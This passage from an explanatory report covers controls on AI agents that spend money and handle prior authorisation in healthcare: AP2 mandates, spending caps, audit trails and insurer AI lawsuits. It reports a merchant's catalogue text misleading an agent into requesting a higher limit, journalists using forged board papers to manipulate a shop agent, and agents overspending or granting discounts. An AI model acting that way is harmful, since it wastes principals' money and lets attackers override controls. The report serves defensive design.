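| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Permitted merchants and items | The exact checkout, which the merchant has signed |
| Payment mandate, for the payment companies | Permitted payees, amounts, dates and payment methods | The exact payee, amount and payment method |

If the user is present, she reviews the finished purchase and signs both closed mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model.

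If she will be away, she signs the two open mandates instead. These contain her conditions and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them alongside the open ones. The merchant checks the purchase against the checkout conditions. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment conditions before it releases the means to pay. AP2 requires these checks to run in ordinary code because its designers treat every language model as a potential attacker.

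If the physiotherapy clinic sold copies of records through AP2, the practice manager could sign open mandates for one copy of Mr Doyle's records, with the clinic as the only payee, a maximum of $30 and an expiry time that evening. The agent could then complete a $25 purchase while she was at lunch. If the clinic asked for $45, the credential provider should refuse, even if misleading text had led the agent to accept the price. The payment companies would see the payee and the amount but only a hash of the checkout, so the payment mandate need not reveal whose records the practice bought.

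In AP2, a payment mandate can cap each payment, set a total budget for repeated payments, and restrict how often the agent pays.

The version of AP2 that Google launched in September 2025 used different documents. According to an earlier copy of AP2's home page, an intent mandate held the conditions for buying when the user was absent, and a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of a specific basket. A payment mandate showed the card network and card issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. Developers who follow a guide from that period will use the wrong documents.

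### Mandates as evidence in a dispute

The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt, so an investigator has two mandates and two receipts to compare. She recomputes the hash of the merchant's checkout and checks that both mandates contain it. She also checks the signatures and conditions, and that each receipt contains the hash of its mandate. If a faulty check had let the clinic charge $45, the signed maximum of $30 would show that the charge exceeded what the manager had authorised.

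How much the signature proves depends on who made it. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The mandate then shows that the company vouched for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence if the company is a party to a dispute.

AP2 leaves it to others to define the dispute procedure, how long each party keeps its documents, and how an investigator obtains them. The practice should therefore store its own copies of these documents with the audit trail.

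### What AP2 leaves unsolved

A user can be misled into signing a higher limit than they intended. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A change to the agent's instructions has weakened its check on the user's limit, and a dishonest merchant's catalogue claims that the purchase may need $80 of "headroom". The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. The user trusts the explanation and signs, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

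Every signature in the example is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, flag any missing restriction on payees, and reject a maximum above the limit the user set. This would help only if the trusted surface received the user's limit from a source other than the agent.

Shared budgets are another weak point. AP2 adds a payment to the running total after approval and doesn't require the amount to be reserved first, so two simultaneous payments could produce the $106 result again unless the checking software adds its own lock. The specification forbids the shopping agent from signing overlapping purchases under one mandate. Payment companies may reject such purchases but don't have to, which leaves part of the enforcement on the agent's side.

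*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked AP2 and three other protocols against 18 properties, including that budgets hold when several payments run at once. It used a program that searches mathematical models of a protocol for sequences of events that break a rule, and found 40 previously undocumented problems across the four protocols combined. The models represent the protocols' specifications rather than the systems companies run. The results show that every step of a payment can be valid while the outcome differs from what the user authorised.

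The AP2 specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but one of its examples gives "100.50". Its example of a total budget is "1000.00", although individual payments are in cents. Two developers who interpret the units differently could set limits that differ by a factor of 100.

The evidence may be incomplete too. Aviv and colleagues point out that a marketplace can appear as the merchant while a hidden seller sets the price and delivers the goods. A company required to delete personal data may also delete documents needed for a dispute. A payment mandate wouldn't cap the cancellation fees from 40 scanner bookings if the agent paid nothing when it made them, so the practice's gateway would still have to count those.

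### How far AP2 is in use

Public evidence of AP2's use consists mostly of announcements and technical support. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that, by Google's count, more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. UCP's *ap2 mandates*, part of the specification for a shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol, describes AP2 as an optional extension that takes effect only if both the business and the agent's platform declare support.

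Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days for x402, a protocol for paying for online services as part of a web request. The figure comes from x402 itself and doesn't show how much the payments were worth. A medical practice probably won't find many clinics that accept AP2 mandates yet, so it would have to rely on its own gateway and its bank's card controls for most payments.

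## How high to set a spending limit and what happens when it is reached

A spending limit should allow ordinary work and stop a fault before it costs more than the organisation can afford. This usually requires a cap on each task, based on what tasks normally cost, and a cap on each day or month, based on how long a fault could run before somebody stops it.

### How to calculate the caps

The practice first logs the cost of every task for a few weeks. The average is a poor guide to the per-task cap because long tasks cost far more than short ones. A model usually processes all the earlier text again at each step, so later steps cost more. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* cites an example from OWASP, a non-profit body that ranks software security risks. In it, the cost of a step rises from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by step 100. If the rise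 were steady, the 100 steps would cost about $25 in total.

The per-task cap therefore goes above the most expensive legitimate task, with a margin. Suppose the practice logs 800 tasks, and the most expensive, for a patient with a very long chart, costs $3.80. About one of the next 800 tasks would probably exceed a $3.80 cap even if nothing went wrong. A $5 cap would interrupt legitimate work less often. Somebody should check the expensive tasks individually before setting the cap, because a fault may have raised the cost of one of them.

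The period cap depends on the largest loss the practice can bear. If the gateway enforces the cap, the loss from a fault can't exceed:

`period cap × number of periods touched before someone stops the fault`

The highest safe spending limit is the loss the organization can bear divided by the number of periods. The limit must still cover legitimate spending on the busiest day, or the agent will stop during normal work.

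A fault can use up a day's spending allowance even if it runs for only part of that day. If the count resets at midnight, a fault that starts shortly before then can use up almost two daily allowances within minutes.

The bound depends on the gateway reserving money before each action and counting every charge. Cancellation charges and fees for records need their own caps.

### A budget for the MRI practice

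The imaging agent handles 40 cases a day at about $0.50 each, or $20 a day. On its busiest day, after a public holiday, it handled 90 cases for $45. Nobody checks on the agent between 18:00 on Friday and 06:00 on Monday, and the practice's partners are willing to lose up to $250 in that time. That period includes parts of four calendar days, so the daily cap can be at most $62.50. The practice sets the daily cap at $60 and the per-task cap at $5.

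Suppose a fault makes an agent spend $5 a minute over a weekend. If the agent stays within one task, the per-task cap stops it after a minute. If it keeps opening new tasks, the loss depends on the other controls.

| Control | Most the fault could cost from Friday 18:00 to Monday 06:00 |
|---|---|
| No cap | $18,000 (60 hours at $300 an hour) |
| $60 per calendar day | $240 |
| $60 in any 24 hours | $180 |
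| $60 on weekdays, $5 on Saturday and Sunday | $130 |
| $60 that a member of staff must renew each working morning | $60 |

With the calendar-day cap, the actual loss would be about $220, because the agent had already spent $20 on Friday's cases. Renewing the budget by hand gives the lowest maximum loss, but the agent can't work if the person who renews it is off sick. A lower weekend cap probably suits this practice better, since the agent has little to do at weekends except check the status of requests.

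Even with a cap, the fault would disrupt Monday's work because it would use up that day's $60 by 00:12. Staff would have to fix the fault, authorise another $20 or so for the day's cases, and record who approved it.

Sometimes no cap meets both conditions. If the busiest day cost $90, the practice could lose $360 over a weekend with a $90 cap, more than the partners would accept. Somebody could check the agent at noon on Saturday and Sunday. A fault could then affect at most two days' spending, so the cap could be as high as $125.

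### The Knight Capital failure

The best-documented case of a limit that didn't stop anything comes from stock trading and involved conventional software. On 1 August 2012, a fault at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

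Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its eight servers still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on the old function, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked his work.

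When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old function and kept trading without counting the shares it had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts.

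Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the old function before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read messages like these. Once they knew something was wrong, they tried to fix the router while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the losses continued after staff noticed the problem.

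Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted that rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to:

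- reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders that exceed price or size limits, or that look like duplicates;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The financial controls must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control. The broker must review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Firms base that certificate on periodic tests of their controls, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body. The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

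The rule doesn't set any dollar amounts. Each broker has to choose "appropriate" thresholds, much as the practice has to choose its own caps.

An agent's hard stop belongs at the last point before an action takes effect, which for the imaging agent is the gateway. The total counted against the limit must include actions still in progress, which Knight's position limits left out. Comparing input with output would also have caught Knight's fault, and the practice's gateway could block submissions once they outnumber the physicians' orders. Staff need to know in advance who may switch the agent off. They should also delete retired instructions and tools, because unused ones may become active again.

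Other parts of the Knight case apply less well to a medical agent. Knight's old code would have failed the same way in a test, whereas an agent may fail on one patient's chart and handle the next 50 correctly. The practice can't price a misleading answer on a questionnaire the way a broker can price its position at any moment. Duplicates are harder to identify, since a second scan for the same patient may be a legitimate follow-up. Stopping the router would have lost Knight some business, while stopping a medical agent can delay somebody's treatment.

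### Agents that ran a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides some evidence of how language models handle money. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15.

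In the second phase, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic showed the agent what it had paid for each item and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic considered such procedures among its most effective changes. The agent still couldn't pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent as "chief executive" to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the second agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a practice should be wary of letting one agent approve another's spending.

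Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* then tested both versions. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. In the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, the agent approved buying a PlayStation 5, cut every price to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times $80, so either a person let the purchase through or the limit failed. After the chief-executive agent was added, a reporter used forged board papers to convince it that the board had suspended its approval powers.

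A cap on purchases couldn't have prevented all of these losses, because giving stock away isn't a purchase. An agent that can waive fees or issue refunds needs a cap on those too. The journalists were trying to break the system, and the models are now old, so the test doesn't show how often a current agent would fail in ordinary use. Newer experiments have larger budgets. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a shop in San Francisco, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its early mistakes included large unnecessary orders.

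### Runaway bills

An agent can also run up a large bill without anybody tricking it. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. It also disrupted business transactions in progress. The calls cost just over $3 each on average, so a limit of $5 per call might not have stopped the agent. At that pace, a daily cap of $500 would have stopped it in under a minute.

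A prepaid balance caps spending only if automatic refills are turned off. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 in a weekend on a coding agent because his account bought more credit automatically, according to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*. He had no spending limit, though many of his employees did.

A thief who steals the key to the practice's account with a model provider can bypass the practice's gateway. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case in which a thief made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million. The practice therefore also needs a spending cap at the provider, and should test that it works. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer received an $18,000 bill after an attacker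 used an exposed key, despite a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap.

Legitimate use can also outgrow a budget. Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and has limited employees to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. The practice should recalculate its caps when its caseload, model or prices change. A person should approve each increase, because a cap that rises automatically with recent spending would also rise if a fault gradually increased spending.

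### Warnings, hard stops and handover

A warning helps only if somebody has time to act on it. If the practice sets one at 80% of its $60 cap, a fault costing $5 a minute will reach the cap less than two and a half minutes after the warning. A warning based on the rate of spending would come sooner. The agent normally spends about $2.50 an hour over an eight-hour day, so an alert set at $10 in an hour would go off about two minutes into the fault.

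The alert should go to a named person's phone, given what happened to Knight's 97 emails. Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint argues in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely examine how agents work. Forcepoint has a commercial interest in the problem, but the gap is plausible wherever separate teams do those jobs.

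When spending reaches the cap, the gateway refuses further paid actions. It can avoid stopping a task halfway by starting each task only when the full $5 per-task allowance is available. Limits can also stop an agent too early. In a Forcepoint simulation that SC Media reports, a research agent used a source that kept suggesting more topics. It made 500 calls, the simulation's maximum, for $10. With a call budget, a limit on follow-up searches and an automatic stop, it made one call for $0.02. These controls contained the cost, but an agent that stops after one call has probably not finished its research, so somebody has to take over.

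Suppose Dr Keane orders an urgent scan at 16:40 for a patient with suspected nerve compression, and the agent has already used up its budget. Delaying the order until the count resets at midnight could cause serious harm. The gateway should immediately send Ms Reyes the patient's name, the order, the deadline and the steps already completed. The message should also include whether the insurer has received a request, so that she doesn't submit a duplicate. If she doesn't respond within ten minutes, the gateway should alert the doctor on duty. Ordinary software can assemble the message from the log, so the handover works even when the agent has no budget left.

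Ms Reyes can then phone the insurer or approve extra spending for that order alone. The practice could also set aside a separate $10 a day for urgent cases. The agent should be able to spend this money only on orders that a clinician has marked urgent, because a faulty agent might label every case urgent.

### Many small actions below an approval threshold

A clinic could avoid a $40 approval threshold by splitting a $117 invoice into three charges of $39. The gateway should therefore add up charges by order, payee and month, and require approval when a total crosses a threshold. A cluster of payments just below $40 is also worth investigating.

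Random checks can find improper payments that stay below every threshold. If 10 of 100 small fees are improper, checking five at random will find at least one improper fee about 42% of the time, and checking 20 will find at least one about 90% of the time. Once staff find an improper payment, they should review the other payments to the same clinic.

### Automatic approval below a set cost

An insurer could let software approve every request below a certain price and send the rest to reviewers. Because the software could only approve, its errors would all be of one kind: paying for care that a reviewer would have rightly refused. In return, the insurer would save the cost of the reviews. If price were all that mattered, it could set the threshold at:

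`cost of one review ÷ share of requests that a review would rightly refuse`

Suppose a review costs $45, within the range PHTI cites for a health plan, and reviewers would rightly refuse 6% of requests. The threshold is then $750. For 10,000 requests averaging $300, reviews would cost $450,000 and prevent $180,000 of unnecessary spending, so automatic approval would save the insurer $270,000. Reviewing a $1,200 scan like Mr Doyle's would prevent $72 of unnecessary spending on average, more than the $45 the review costs.

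The 6% figure is invented, and a real insurer would struggle to measure it. Its denial rate isn't a good substitute, because some denials are mistaken. The share could also rise once providers learned the threshold. If it rose to 20%, the same 10,000 requests would include $600,000 of unnecessary care, and the threshold should fall to $225. The insurer could track the share by having reviewers examine a random sample of requests after approval, without withdrawing coverage from those patients.

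Price also doesn't reflect how much a service could harm a patient. A cheap opioid prescription can do more harm than an expensive scan, so the insurer should exclude some services from automatic approval whatever they cost.

A cap on total approvals creates a different problem if the insurer refuses requests once the cap is reached, because the decision then depends on the time of day. Suppose the insurer limits automatic approvals to $100,000 a day in case the software develops a fault. Two patients with identical charts need the same $600 scan. The request that arrives at 10:00 is approved, and the one that arrives at 16:00, after the software has reached the cap, is refused.

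Reaching the cap should therefore change only who decides. A reviewer should apply the same criteria by the same deadline, without seeing how much the insurer has approved that day. The insurer also needs enough reviewers, since a wait of several weeks has much the same effect as a refusal. Otherwise, a manager could reduce spending by lowering the cap, without changing the coverage criteria. The insurer should log each request that the cap diverts, how long it waited and the result, so that an auditor can compare approval rates before and after the cap took effect.

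### Harms that have no price

Suppose the practice adds an agent that texts patients about their appointments. At one cent a text, a $60 budget would let a faulty agent tell 6,000 patients that their scans had been cancelled. The practice needs to limit the number of patients the agent can contact.

The practice can use the same method but count patients. The agent normally texts 30 patients on a weekday, and staff could phone about 100 patients in a day to correct a mistake. The practice lets the agent text up to 50 patients each weekday and none at weekends. A fault that ran from Friday evening to Monday morning would reach at most 100 people.

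| Limit | Example | Harm it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Patients contacted | 50 each weekday | Wrong information reaching many people |
| Messages to one patient | Two a day | Confusion and distress |
| Charts opened | 60 a day | Unnecessary access to private records |
| Appointments cancelled | Three a day without staff approval | Patients losing their place in the queue |
| Submissions for one order | One, unless staff approve another | Duplicate requests at the insurer |

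These limits count every patient equally, but cancelling one urgent scan could do more harm than sending 50 mistaken reminders. The practice should therefore require a person's approval before the agent cancels or postpones any urgent appointment, even if it is the agent's first cancellation that day.

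## Why records matter more when agents move from notes to prior authorisation and care coordination

An agent that stays within every limit on its spending and its contacts with patients can still send an insurer a wrong answer. Whether anybody corrects that answer in time depends on who reads it first. The case for keeping better records as agents move beyond drafting notes rests on four premises:

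1. The clinician who saw the patient reads and signs a drafted note, so there is a check before anyone uses it.
2. An agent that handles authorisations acts on other organisations before anyone has read each step.
3. The harm, a delay or a refusal, appears later and elsewhere, and the patient may contest it.
4. Agents take too many steps for people to read them all at the time.

None of these claims is entirely right, but where they hold, the record becomes the main way to find, explain and repair an agent's errors. The exceptions affect what a practice should record.

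### Errors in drafted notes

The argument depends on a clinician's signature being a stronger check than it is. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-drafted notes. About 1.5% of the sentences contained something invented, and the clinicians classed 44% of those errors as major. At that rate, ten notes of 30 sentences each would contain four or five invented sentences, about two of them with major errors. The drafts also left out 3.45% of what was said in the consultations. These are averages over 18 set-ups, and current products may do better.

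Clinicians don't catch every error either. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A doctor who has just examined a patient may read a note more carefully than a reply to a message, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often errors in notes go uncorrected.

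An error that a clinician misses when signing a note can also end up in an insurance request. Suppose Mr Doyle tells Dr Keane that he started physiotherapy about six weeks ago, but an ambient scribe writes that he has completed six weeks of it, and Dr Keane signs the note. The imaging agent can then quote the signed note instead of estimating the duration from the physiotherapy letter. Its decision record would look better than the real one, which at least labelled "six weeks" as an estimate. To find the mistake, an investigator would need the scribe's draft, Dr Keane's changes to it, and a link from the questionnaire back to the note.

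Drafting tools therefore need records too. But Dr Keane had a chance to correct the note, whereas nobody at the practice saw the questionnaire before the insurer did.

### Payers' claim that AI does not deny care

Insurers could reply that a person reads the request before it can harm the patient. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not decide whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget reports similar statements from Cigna and Aetna. Optum, a UnitedHealth business, sells software that extracts clinical details from providers' records and presents them to an insurer's reviewers. "We do not and will not automate denials," Optum's Dr Kontor said in *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* (Becker's). Most of the first insurers to use the software still have a person make each decision.

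But as Stacie Sutter argued, software can affect who gets refused by choosing which cases a clinician examines. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. An insurer receives 1,000 requests for medical scans, 800 with records that its software reads easily and 200 with scanned letters. Both groups of patients need the scans equally. The software approves what it can and refers the rest to reviewers, who refuse a quarter of the cases they see.

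| | Easily read records | Scanned letters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 |
| Approved by software | 640 (80%) | 60 (30%) |
| Referred to a reviewer | 160 | 140 |
| Refused by a reviewer | 40 | 35 |
| Share of all requests refused | 5% | 17.5% |

Patients with scanned letters are three and a half times as likely to be refused, although the software never refused anyone. An auditor who had only the 75 refusals would find a reviewer's name on each but could not see the difference in refusal rates. To see it and trace it to the software, she would also need the 700 software approvals, the cases that reviewers approved, and the software's reason for sending each case to a reviewer.

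Sutter wants insurers to publish separate approval, denial and overturn rates for requests that software refers to clinicians and requests that it doesn't. She isn't opposed to automation, and her own company, Ensemble Health Partners, works with a national insurer to process radiology requests without manual work on either side. She reports a 92% success rate.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth is defending a similar position in federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

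Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and the other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. The newsletter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and says staff who missed it risked discipline.

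No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage, and UnitedHealth calls the idea that it did a "faulty premise". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Judge John Tunheim found that federal law overrides several of the state claims but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Those two claims depend on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that the program caused the increase.

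The lawsuit therefore depends on who or what made each decision, and an audit trail should show this. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which documents UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and staff training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Analyses of whether it met generally accepted medical standards |
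| nH Predict | How it works, who developed it, its goals, and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital, and documents on buying naviHealth to handle those claims | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of its use of AI on these claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
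| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend care after hospital | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | None specified |

The plaintiffs can use these documents to investigate how staff used the predictions, but they can't recalculate a prediction without the rules and data. To reconstruct one patient's case, they would need the predicted length of stay, when each employee saw it, the clinical notes available at that time, and the reason for the final date. If nobody saved those details in 2022, the plaintiffs can't get them now, even with a court order.

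The case also shows how long a dispute can last. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. The dates may slip further. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier.

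### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare is testing AI in prior authorisation under terms that give its contractors a financial interest in refusals. The test, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and runs until December 2031. It covers people in traditional Medicare, the government-run plan, which had rarely required prior authorisation.

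The programme applies to treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes for wounds. Counts range from 13 services in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* to 41 in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), probably because some sources group several procedures together.

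Private technology companies process the requests. Oklahoma's contractor is Humata Health. Hughes (2026) reported in *R1 drills down on AI prior authorizations with Humata buy* that R1, which manages medical billing, set out to buy Humata in August. Old logs may be lost if the buyer replaces software after a sale like this, so a contract should specify who keeps them.

The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, an article by health economists, says the software denies requests it classes as unnecessary, but CMS says licensed clinicians make those decisions. The companies receive a percentage of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they refuse. CMS has said it will penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026).

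A penalty has to be large to offset that incentive if most wrongful refusals go unnoticed. Suppose a contractor earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and CMS detects one wrongful refusal in ten. Ten wrongful refusals would earn the contractor $900, so the penalty for the one CMS detects must be at least $900 to remove the profit. If CMS checked more refusals and detected half of the wrongful ones, a $100 penalty for each would be enough. To make those checks, CMS needs records of what the provider sent and why the contractor refused the request, including for patients who never appealed.

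The first results measure how much care patients received, not whether the decisions were right. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the change in the six states between January and June 2026 with the change in the rest of the country. Relative to the earlier level, visits for the spinal injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other services by 19.5%. According to HealthDay, Neprash said they could not yet tell whether patients had gone without treatment they needed.

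Patients may miss treatment because their requests were refused or are still waiting, or because their doctors stopped offering it, and a fall in visits doesn't show which. CBS News describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection. He learned on one trip that he needed approval, and made a second to get the injection. His clinic then asked him to return to fill in a form, and he hasn't gone. If he never gets his next injection, there may be no request to audit or refusal to appeal.

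Patients and doctors interviewed for the article also complained of errors and long waits, though interviews can't show how common these problems are. Executives at some contractors said they were adding features to the software in the spring, so an investigator would need to know which version handled a request in February.

### Epic's checks and the Humana pilot

Automation is also reducing the number of people on the provider's side who read a request. In mid-2026, Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records in the US, introduced a check that tells clinicians immediately whether an insurer requires approval for a treatment. Epic launched it with four health systems, including Ochsner Health in Louisiana, and with the insurers UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health. Sixteen more insurers were testing it.

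The check automates only the first step of prior authorisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live* explains that two further standards cover gathering the documents and submitting the request, and that Epic wants to automate the whole process. Staff must still make sure the evidence supports the request, and the insurer still makes the decision.

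The answer on whether a treatment needs approval can also change between the order and the treatment. Epic repeats the query as the appointment approaches, and acknowledges in Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) that accuracy depends on insurers keeping their information up to date. Suppose the insurer's system replies on 3 March that a scan needs no approval, then on 20 March that it does. If the log keeps only the latest reply, staff will seem to have ignored the requirement for 17 days, so the practice should save each reply with the date and time it arrived.

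The pilot that Humana and Ochsner announced in December goes further. According to *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026), it uses AI within Ochsner's record system to "largely automate" requests, and Humana is already talking to other health systems about it. That phrase doesn't specify who is responsible for the result. The most important things to record are whether someone at Ochsner confirms the evidence before it is sent and whether a clinician at Humana reviews whatever the software doesn't approve.

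In a separate project, Ochsner has used software from Latent Health since late 2023 to find the evidence for medication requests, which pharmacists then review. Approval time fell to four or five minutes, according to MedCity News' *Ochsner Health Scales AI Tool After Its Cuts Prior Authorization Time* (2025). Humana's system with athenahealth, another supplier of electronic records, by contrast resolves over 70% of requests "touch-free", according to Pennic's *Humana and athenahealth Expand Nationwide FHIR-Based Electronic Prior Authorization Across 180,000 Clinicians* (2026). If one company's software prepares a request and another's approves it, there may be nobody who reads the evidence until the decision is investigated.

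Humana says it decides at least 95% of complete electronic requests within one business day. Whether it keeps that promise depends on when a request counts as complete, so both sides should log when the provider sent each document and when the insurer declared the file complete.

In a survey of 73 provider organisations by Innovaccer, a health software company, and CHIME, an association of health technology executives, leaders at 72% said they still handled prior authorisation entirely by hand. NewsBreak's *Prior authorizations remain manual at most health systems despite widespread AI use* reports that they worried more about AI's accuracy than its cost.

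### Whether people could read everything

The argument from volume is weaker for a small practice than for an insurer. If each of the imaging agent's 40 daily cases produced eight records, as Mr Doyle's did, reviewing each record for 30 seconds would take two hours and 40 minutes a day. Checking only the most important answer in each case against the chart might take two minutes a case, or 80 minutes a day. Doctors told the AMA that each request takes 20 minutes, so handling the same cases by hand would take more than 13 hours. The practice could therefore check the most important answer in every case and still save most of the labour.

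Cost is the main obstacle to reading everything for insurers too. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 53 million requests in 2024. Spending ten minutes reviewing each one would take about 8.8 million hours, or about 4,400 people working full time for a year, which is expensive but possible. Following every step of every agent at both the practice and the insurer would take far longer and would remove much of the reason for using agents.

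A record doesn't prevent errors by itself, so it shouldn't replace checks before submission. The imaging agent logged its estimate at 09:14:31 and submitted the request 53 seconds later, with the warning already in the log. If the gateway had held back every request whose record contained an estimate, Ms Reyes could have asked the physiotherapy clinic for the dates before the insurer saw the form. This would work only if the agent labelled its estimates reliably, so somebody would still need to check a few of the requests that weren't held back.

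### What appeals reveal without a log

Overturn rates, the share of appealed denials that end in approval, can expose a problem even if an insurer withholds its logs, because patients know when they win an appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal investigation in which about 95% of the denied skilled nursing stays that patients appealed were eventually approved. For requests that naviHealth handled, the figure was 97%. Even without reading any traces, a regulator can see that rates this high deserve an explanation.

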